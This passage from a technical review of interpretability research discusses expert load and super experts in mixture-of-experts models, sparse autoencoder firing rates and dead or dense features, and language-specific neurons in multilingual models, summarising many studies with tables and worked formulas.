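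Aleksandrov and colleagues found that removing certain experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B does much more damage. Three of the model's 6,144 experts are "super experts": expert 68 in layer 1, expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3. They produce the model's massive activations, which create attention sinks. Their load is between 0.1 and 1.3 times the average, so ranking experts by load would not identify them as important. None of them is in the committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues list for an early layer of the same model (experts 38, 40, 80 and 93).

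The task was to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted labels match the correct ones. About a third of the comments need no label, so a model that never gives one scores about 0.33. Removing the three super experts reduced the original model's score from 0.466 to 0.328, because the model no longer produced readable answers. Aleksandrov and colleagues also adapted the model to the task in seven ways without changing its weights, which raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.84. Removing the super experts that were still active in these versions lowered six of the scores to 0.328 and the seventh to 0.409.

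They then deleted the least-used half of the experts in every layer. In two of the adapted versions, this deleted all three super experts, and every answer became unreadable. When they deleted the same number of experts but spared the super experts, the scores recovered almost completely:

| Adapted version of Qwen3-30B-A3B | All experts | Least-used half deleted | Same number deleted, super experts spared |
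|---|---|---|---|
| 200 learned vectors in the prompt | 0.816 | 0.330 | 0.803 |
| 500 learned vectors in every attention layer | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.768 |

This control is convincing because it separates the effect of the three experts from the effect of deleting half the network. It also shows that most of the rarely used experts were unnecessary for this task.

The effect is much weaker in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its two super experts have outputs as large as 43,000 and 52,700, compared with at most 800 in Qwen3, yet removing both changed most scores only slightly. The largest drop was from 0.784 to 0.726. The model probably depends less on attention sinks because each of its attention heads has a learned option to attend to no token. An expert's output size is therefore no more reliable than its load as a sign of importance.

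Engmann and colleagues measured how switching off an expert affected only the prediction at the same position. Their audit would therefore miss most of the effect of a super expert that creates an attention sink at the first token, because such an expert affects the predictions at all later positions.

### What deleting the least-used experts costs

He et al. deleted the least-used experts of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for programming, without retraining it. Average accuracy on seven maths tests fell from 79.7% with all 64 experts per layer to 69.4% with 48, 60.4% with 32 and 34.3% with 24. They conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge the model needs. But they did not delete random experts for comparison, so their results don't show whether load was a good guide to which experts to delete.

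Wang, Tao and colleagues did make this comparison, on the general version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured load on web text for the general tests and on maths problems for the maths tests. Their own two methods choose experts whose outputs together cover those of the whole layer, and also take load into account. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Model and tests | Share kept | All experts | Random deletion | Least-used deleted | Better of the two new methods |
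|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 75% | 59.3 | 41.9 | 45.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 50% | 59.3 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 75% | 28.5 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 50% | 28.5 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 75% | 77.3 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 50% | 77.3 | 48.2 | 29.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | 75% | 79.9 | 48.9 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
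| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | 50% | 79.9 | 10.9 | 53.0 | 60.9 |

Choosing which experts to delete by load works better than choosing at random in seven of the eight rows, often by a wide margin on maths. In the exception, choosing by load may have deleted all three super experts, which deleting a random half would do only one time in eight. That explanation would need testing.

In *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, Li and Liu (2026) also found load useful. Before fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths, they replaced half of the experts with slightly altered copies of the others. When they chose the experts by load, the average score on six maths competitions was 4.78 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was only slightly larger, at 5.16 points, when they chose by output size multiplied by routing weight, and it was 2.54 points when they used output size alone.

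However, Li and Liu's analysis of the ordinarily fine-tuned model shows that a high load doesn't always mean an expert is important. The half of the experts that scored lowest on maths before fine-tuning received 25.7% of the routing at first and 41.6% afterwards. Li and Liu then deleted the lowest-scoring half from the fine-tuned model. The average score fell only from 37.85 to 37.73, although these experts had been handling roughly 40% of the routing.

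Wang, Ma and colleagues switched off the least-used experts that together handled 10% of the routing, and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups that handled the same share. In seven of eight models, switching off the least-used group did more damage than switching off a random group did on average, so damage isn't simply proportional to load. This doesn't mean that a rarely used expert matters more than a busy one, because it takes more rarely used experts than average ones to make up 10%.

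### Why load can guide pruning and still fail the audit

The audit and the pruning studies measure different things. The audit compares experts that the router has already selected for the same token. Pruning removes an expert from every token, so its total effect also depends on how often the router selects it:

average damage per token ≈ load × average damage when selected

Suppose that switching off any selected expert raises a token's loss by 0.01 nats. Deleting an expert with a load of 20% then raises the average loss by 0.002 nats per token, while deleting one with a load of 1% raises it by 0.0001, so the second is the better one to delete. Load would be a perfect guide to pruning in this case, but it would still fail the audit because it doesn't predict which expert matters more to a token that uses both. Super experts are an exception to this pattern because removing them does so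 much damage.

Redundancy makes the formula less accurate. After an expert is pruned, the router sends its tokens to other experts. If these compute something similar, even a busy expert may be dispensable, which fits Li and Liu's result. Conversely, two experts that can replace each other may both look unimportant until someone deletes both. This is probably why Wang, Tao and colleagues got better results by choosing experts as a group.

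Engmann and colleagues accept that pruning by such statistics can work, but argue that this is because most ways of choosing which experts to remove are about equally harmless in the early layers. This is plausible for light pruning, but it can't explain why deleting half of the experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B by load kept the average maths score at 53.0%, while deleting half at random reduced it to 10.9%.

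### A placebo for changes in activations

Comparisons of load or activations between two conditions also need to control for differences in the input text. When Aleksandrov and colleagues used an optimised text prompt with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Gini coefficient of its expert load rose from 0.635 to 0.729. But the new prompt also increased the average input from 153 tokens to 2,154. The coefficient hardly changed on the comments, which were the same in both conditions (0.757 and 0.759). The overall load changed mainly because the router was processing different text.

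They ran a more thorough test on Gemma 2 2B, a model without experts, using the same comment-labelling task. They adapted the model in three ways: with an optimised text prompt, with learned vectors in the prompt, and with learned vectors in every attention layer. As a placebo, they padded the original prompt to a matching length with text not optimised for the task. All three adaptations improved the labelling, while the padding made it worse.

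Several common measurements of the residual stream nevertheless looked similar under the adaptations and under padding. Aleksandrov and colleagues measured how far each comment's vector shifted from its position under the original prompt. In layer 6, a single average shift accounted for 96% to 98% of the squared size of the shifts under the three adaptations and 95% under padding. In layer 18, the remaining variation had an effective rank of 476 to 573 with the adaptations and 500 with padding. A probe trained on the original model to read the correct labels from its activations also became less accurate in both cases.

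Padding did not imitate every effect of the adaptations. It moved the vectors less than any of them did, and it made the labelling worse. However, the size of the shift was not a measure of success, since the optimised text prompt also moved the vectors less than the learned vectors did and still improved the labelling.

The useful part of the change was in how the shift varied from comment to comment, which the average shift leaves out. Adding the average shift to the original model's activations recovered only about 2% of the improvement, no more than adding a random vector of the same length. Aleksandrov and colleagues then took pairs of adapted models and added, in layer 20, the exact difference between the two models' vectors for each comment. This removed 92% of the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions for one pair and 83% for another.

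## Firing rates of sparse autoencoder features

Statistics about neurons, experts and residual-stream dimensions are hard to interpret because these units are part of a network's design and need not each match a single property of the input. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split activations into separate features and record how often each feature fires. The benefit is disputed, partly because neurons may already be about as sparse a basis as SAE features.

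### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE takes in one activation vector x at a time, such as a token's residual stream after a certain layer. It first computes a pre-activation for every feature in its dictionary:

p = W_enc (x − b) + b_enc

This is the encoder. The W's and b's are learned weights and biases. A sparsity rule σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, and what remains are the features' activations:

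z = σ(p)

Finally, the decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to rebuild the input:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training minimises the reconstruction error, in some designs with a penalty on the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The traditional sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses ReLU and relies on a penalty to keep most activations at zero. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k largest pre-activations for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

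For example, suppose an SAE has learned the directions of the three colours stored in two neurons, and all its biases are zero. If only green is present, at strength 3, ReLU again removes the other two colours, and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

If red at strength 2 and green at strength 1 occur together, the stored pair is (1.5, 0.87). The products are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE detects red at strength 1.5 instead of 2 and misses green. The squared error is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.15. Like superposition, SAEs therefore depend on features rarely occurring together.

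### The firing-rate histogram

Since the sparsity rule outputs exact zeros, the observer doesn't need to choose a cut-off for counting an SAE feature as active.

In a TopK SAE, the average firing rate always equals k divided by the number of features, so it doesn't depend on what the SAE has learned. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, it is 0.78%. The differences between features are more informative, so a standard first check on a new SAE is a histogram of firing rates, usually on a logarithmic scale. Dead features are at the far left and features that fire on a large share of tokens are at the far right.

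*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes dead features as wasted capacity. If 70% of the 8,192 features were dead, the rest would have to fire on 2.6% of tokens on average, and some might have to represent several concepts.

A histogram can look healthy even if the SAE has missed most of the features it should have found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The features' firing rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

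When every true feature had the same firing rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the uneven rates caused its failure. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 even with equal rates. A concept that is rare in the training text may therefore have no SAE feature, and a histogram of the existing features can't show that it is missing.

### Features that are dead before training starts

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares SAEs trained with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no features were dead for the language model GPT-2, compared with 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

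A feature was counted as dead if it never fired on 100,000 test examples. By the 3/N rule, such a feature could still fire on up to 3 in 100,000 inputs. However, the share of dead features levelled off at about this sample size, which suggests that few of the features counted as dead were ones that fire rarely.

Many of the features were dead before training began. In the affected layers, some dimensions have a large value that hardly changes from one input to the next, unlike massive activations, which occur only on a few tokens. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose random initial weight on that dimension is 0.01 gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. The same thing happened to the neurons in Norton's Pong agents.

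Simon and colleagues measure the size of this offset with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ lists the mean of each dimension, σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension, and the bars stand for a vector's length. For two dimensions with means of 3 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the lengths are 3 and 1, so γ = 3.

The share of dead features follows from γ in a few steps:

1. Before training, the biases are zero, so a feature with encoder weights w has the pre-activation w·μ + w·(x − μ). The first term is a constant shift, and the second varies with the input.
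2. The weights are random, so the shifts of different features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The varying term has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Among N inputs, the largest value of the varying term is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26.
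4. A feature is dead if its shift is so negative that even this largest value can't lift the sum above zero. That means a shift more than C/γ of its own standard deviations below zero.

The probability is therefore

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

At γ = 1 this probability is Φ(−4.26), or one feature in 100,000. As γ grows, it approaches 50%, because half of the features have a negative shift.

A TopK SAE can have many more dead features, because a feature fires only if its pre-activation is both positive and among the k largest. When the offset is large, the same features are selected on every input. Simon and colleagues' approximation for this case is Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of features. It becomes accurate when γ is above about 3. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42.

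| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | formula not accurate |
| 4.26 | 16% | 92% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its SAE's features were dead before training, as the formula predicts. For the ESM3 layer that Simon and colleagues studied most closely, γ is about 8 and 83% of features were dead, lower than the predicted 97%. The formula can overestimate partly because it assumes a normal distribution. Some real activations include rare extreme values, which occasionally make an otherwise dead feature fire.

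Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead features was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. A rank correlation compares the order of the values and ignores their size. The combinations come from only 19 models, and layers of the same model tend to be similar, so they are weaker evidence than 454 independent tests.

### Subtracting the mean

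Simon and colleagues removed the offset by setting the SAE's initial bias b to the centre of the activations. The share of features that were dead at the start fell from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero for ESM3. In experiments on artificial data, they varied γ directly, and the number of dead features rose with it. Together, these results are strong evidence that the offset causes dead features.

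Ordinary training can also learn the right bias, but slowly. Features that are dead only because they never rank in the top k tend to revive within about 200,000 steps, as the features that outrank them shrink. A feature whose pre-activation is always negative receives no gradient and cannot revive until the bias changes. With the bias frozen, these features stayed dead permanently. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

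AuxK, a common remedy, trains the dead features to predict what the live ones fail to reconstruct. In the ESM3 layer, it reduced the share of dead features at the end of training from about 75% to 25%. Subtracting the mean kept the share near zero.

The additional live features were useful. Simon and colleagues tested SAE features on 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted the concepts that at least one feature identified well. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 features covered 73. With the mean subtracted, an SAE a quarter of that size covered 100. This is a larger benefit than Cetin and colleagues got from reviving dead neurons.

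For the genomic model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at the start even after subtracting the mean. Four of the 4,096 principal components (the independent directions of variation) accounted for 99% of the variance in the model's activations, so only features aligned with those directions could rank high enough for TopK to select them. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in all directions left no dead features.

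Dead features are mostly avoidable in SAEs trained on language models. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, although too high a learning rate or sparsity penalty can still cause them during training.

### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

SAE features that fire often are called dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and examines whether they reflect something in the language model or are a by-product of SAE training.

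Their main test used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the end of the model. They trained an SAE, found the directions of its dense features, and removed everything along those directions from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense features. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, and an SAE trained on the remaining activations again had many dense features. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features.

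Most of the very dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues give each feature i an antipodality score:

s_i = max over j of [ cos(enc_i, enc_j) · cos(dec_i, dec_j) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and enc and dec are the features' encoder and decoder weights. If feature j is the exact opposite of feature i, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

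Dense features can occur in pairs because an SAE feature's activation can't be negative. To represent a quantity that is sometimes above and sometimes below zero, the SAE needs one feature for the positive values and another for the negative values. If the quantity is above zero half the time, each feature can fire on up to 50% of tokens, even though the model has only one variable. The number of dense features therefore overstates the number of dense signals.

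Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted some of the dense features into six types:

| Type | What the features track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Ablating some of them changes how certain the predictions are |
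| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a feature most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts firing fairly well |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | The feature points in nearly the same direction |

The position features resemble the positional neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT. It makes sense for a model to represent position on every token, because position is always somewhat relevant to predicting the next one.

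Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested two of the types by intervening on the model. Ablating one pair of nullspace features made the next-token predictions more certain, but the effect was much smaller when they kept the scaling factor of the final normalisation fixed. This suggests that the model uses the pair to add length to the residual stream. Normalisation then shrinks everything else, which makes the predictions less certain. Ablating other nullspace features had hardly any effect.

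Researchers tested the context-binding features by steering the model's activations towards one member of a pair and asking another language model which topic the output matched. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the second model could not match the output to a topic in 2–5% of cases when it had examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. A person who labelled such a feature from its strongest activations across many documents would probably find no common theme.

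### Are dense features artefacts?

Other researchers treat dense features as a fault in the SAE, and some have added a penalty to the training loss to remove them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both that work and the paper in defense of dense features.

One reason to call dense features artefacts is that an SAE is meant to explain activations with features that are rare and easy to interpret, and a feature that fires on half of all tokens is neither. Such a feature could also be a blend of many sparse features that the SAE failed to separate. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues think some dense features are blends of this kind, and they explain fewer than half of the dense features they found.

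The retraining experiment shows that dense features depend on a particular part of the residual stream, but not that each dense feature matches a variable the model uses. Many different sets of directions can describe several simultaneously active signals equally well, and the SAE may have learned a set that the model doesn't use.

Simon and colleagues' work suggests another way a dense feature could be an artefact and still pass the test. A large constant offset in the activations makes some features fire on every input. Removing the directions of those features would also remove the offset, so a new SAE would have fewer such features. The offset probably can't explain most dense features in Gemma, since it wouldn't produce features that follow sentence position or topic. But it could account for some of the unexplained ones, and retraining on mean-centred activations would be an easy way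 to check.

Given this evidence, penalising high firing rates seems risky. If the model does track position on every token, an SAE without a dense feature for position still has to reconstruct that signal, and may spread it over many sparse features that are harder to recognise. However, a high firing rate doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful.

### Does firing rate predict interpretability?

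An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to examine by hand. Researchers usually have a language model read passages on which a feature fires and write a short explanation of the feature. They then ask a model to predict from the explanation alone where the feature fires in new passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores for nearly all of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder for MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level the paper treats as guessing.

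Firing rate had no apparent correlation with interpretability in this study. One feature fired on 99.3% of a sample of 500,000 tokens and scored 0.40 for interpretability. Another, explained as marking detailed comparisons with earlier images, fired on 86.8% and scored 0.67. One of the most interpretable features, for a raised hemidiaphragm (one side of the main breathing muscle), scored 0.97 and fired on only 159 tokens, or 0.03%.

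Bouzid and colleagues tested steering by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream and having a language model judge whether the report changed in the intended way. Among 50 highly interpretable features, those that fired more often tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The researchers suggest this is because the model has learned frequent concepts more thoroughly.

The results come from one SAE. The researchers later noticed that they had accidentally reversed the sizes of its nested feature groups, which they think slightly reduced interpretability. The language model that wrote the explanations had no access to the X-rays, so features that respond to something in an image may have scored too low.

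Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that firing rate can still be informative on average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, and had higher interpretability scores. Explanations of unstable features mentioned fragments of words ("substring") in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

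Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the importance of stable and unstable features by switching them off in the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions, so firing rate alone doesn't explain the difference in importance.

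This is compatible with the radiology study. Two groups can have different average firing rates even if the rate is a poor way to judge any single feature, and the two studies used very different models and texts. The GPT-2 results also suggest that reproducibility is more useful than firing rate for deciding which features to trust.

The share of features that are reproducible depends on the SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for a much larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B.

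Unstable features together cover nearly the same directions in each SAE, so they are not pure noise. SAEs trained with different seeds apparently divide the same region of activation space in different ways. The firing rate of an unstable feature therefore depends partly on the training run, and another SAE may have no matching feature to compare it with.

### Interpretable features from random transformers

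Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* whether a high interpretability score shows that a language model has learned the concept in question. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version had the model's weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these two kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output).

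A control experiment kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the vectors carried no information about which tokens were in the text.

For each SAE, a language model explained 100 randomly chosen features and tried to identify the tokens on which they fired. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. The SAEs also often reconstructed activations about equally well for trained and random models.

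A random network can't have learned about grammar or geography, but it does preserve some of the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Σ a_j f_j. Multiplying by a matrix W, even a random one, gives

W x = Σ a_j (W f_j)

The directions have changed but the amounts a_j have not, so each feature is active on exactly the same tokens and has the same firing rate. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that the output of a random network with ReLU still looked sparse, in some cases sparser than its input.

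The features in random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activations over the vocabulary, which is low when a feature responds to few tokens. Entropy stayed low in the random models but rose from early to late layers in the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract.

A feature that fires only on "school" fires as often as the word occurs, whatever the model has learned. Since a few words are very common and most are rare, even a random model could produce a firing-rate histogram with a plausible spread. The histogram and a good average interpretability score are evidence of learned computation only if a random version of the model does worse.

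### Replies to the random-transformer test

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring method partly explained them. A feature that fires on one token is the easiest to explain and predict. An average score counts such a feature as much as one that detects sarcasm, so two SAEs can have the same average even if only one of them has abstract features.

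Heap and colleagues largely agree. Their own entropy measure shows a difference between trained and random models, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from the trained ones. They also mention two earlier studies in which training clearly mattered. In one-layer transformers, interpretability scores separated trained from random models well. In models that play chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure when the weights were trained. Heap and colleagues suggest chess may be different because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the way words are.

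Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by randomising the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the average interpretability score was 0.88 with this restriction and 0.90 without it. The restricted SAE's features also worked about as well as the ordinary one's for editing facts in the model, for example to make it place Paris in Japan.

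This restriction still leaves the SAE a lot of room to learn, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, and the SAE has 73,728 features to adjust. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely in a JumpReLU SAE, the share of variance it reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while the looser restriction lowered it only to 0.79. With a fully random encoder in the BatchTopK SAE, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training therefore improves the SAE, but several standard tests measure the improvement poorly.

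## Neurons that fire more for one language than for others

Comparing a unit's firing rates on different kinds of input shows its selectivity, meaning which inputs make it fire. An overall firing rate doesn't show this. Languages are a good test case because researchers know which language each text is in and can collect millions of examples. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in multilingual language models that fire mainly on one or two languages, and then switched those neurons off.

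### Entropy across languages

Their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), has four steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model, and record each neuron's firing rate in each language.
2. Divide each neuron's rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the results p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p. It is low if one language accounts for most of the total.
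4. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, about 1% of the total, provided that their firing rate in at least one language is above a threshold.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B. Every selected neuron in that model therefore fires on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. This rules out neurons like OPT's token detectors, since no single word makes up half of a text.

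Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 54% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.43 | yes |
| General | 30% | 28% | 32% | 30% | 1.385 | no |
| Rarely active | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.43 | no |

The specialised neuron's rates add up to 60%, so the normalised values are 0.9 for French and 0.033 for each of the others. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 3 × 0.033 ln 0.033, or 0.09 + 0.34 = 0.43. The general neuron is very close to the maximum for four languages, which is ln 4, or 1.386. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of languages, 1.5 for the specialised neuron and 4.0 for the general one. The third neuron has the same entropy as the first because normalising removes the overall level, and only the threshold excludes it. (For this example, the threshold is 50%.)

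The score also depends on which languages are in the comparison. A neuron that fires on all Romance languages will look specific to French if French is the only Romance language included. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

### Where the neurons are

Tang and colleagues compared English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They mainly studied three sizes of LLaMA-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, whose training data has a more even mix of languages but no Japanese. In LLaMA-2 70B they selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. English had only 836, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. These counts add up to about 34,500, more than the 23,000 selected, because some neurons belong to more than one language. Chinese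 and Japanese, for example, shared about a quarter of theirs.

The neurons are concentrated near the two ends of the 80-layer network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the bottom layers convert different languages into a shared representation and the top layers convert it back into the words of one language. In support, they found that the model's activations for translations of the same text quickly become more similar in the early layers and less similar again later. BLOOM doesn't fit this account of the bottom layers, since the first nine of its 30 layers contain at most five language-specific neurons altogether.

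### What switching them off does

When Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero, perplexity rose mainly for that language. They also had LLaMA-2 70B answer general questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Language of the questions | No neurons off | Random neurons off | That language's neurons off | Most harmful other set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
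| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Switching off random neurons hardly changed the ratings, so the damage depends on which neurons are off. But "language-specific" is too strong a name for some of the neurons given that name, because the French answers were almost as bad with the Spanish neurons off as with the French ones off.

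With the Simplified Chinese neurons turned off, the model answered a question about climbing Mount Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The answer was still relevant, so in this example the neurons affected the form of the text more than its content. This fits the thesis of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

Raising the neurons' activation also worked. LLaMA-2 often replies in the wrong language. It answered only 40% of the Indonesian questions in Indonesian, but 99% when Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text. The ratings for content improved in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese. However, neurons may not be the best place to intervene. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that a simple method based on differences between mean residual-stream activations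 consistently beat more complex ones on *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model's output language.

### Language differences that firing rates miss

LAPE ignores how strongly a neuron fires and treats all negative values alike. In LLaMA models it also uses only the gate value, SiLU(g), and leaves out the factor u. If a neuron's gate value is always around 3 on French and around 1 on every other language, it fires on every token in every language. LAPE then gives it the highest possible entropy, even though its gate value identifies French perfectly.

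*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of gate values instead. For two languages with densities p and q, the overlap is

overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method divides the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible, and selects the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is small. It then assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group.

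The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B by ablating the selected neurons, replacing their activations with their mean over the other languages. Per neuron, ablating the new selection damaged predictions in the target language 4.9 times as much as ablating LAPE's selection. Most of LAPE's neurons mattered little. Of the 4,587 it selected, 3,598 were not in the new selection, and ablating these raised the loss in their own language by only 0.10 on average. Ablating the 989 neurons that both methods selected raised it by 0.27.

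The difference was greatest for English. LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage, while those from the new method raised the loss by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of the new English neurons have a negative average on English text, so counting positive values misses them. Tang and colleagues had suggested that LLaMA-2 needs few English neurons because English makes up about 90% of its training data. They may have found so few partly because of how they measured activity.

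Chinese was the exception, with almost no neurons specific to it. The new method found 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese, and ablating them raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

Replacing these neurons' activations with a mean from other languages changes them by a large amount, which could be harmful whichever neurons were chosen. As a control, the researchers shifted randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. Ablating a language's neurons also reduced accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points on reading comprehension and 9.4 on school maths, with almost no change in other languages.

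### Attempts to improve weaker languages

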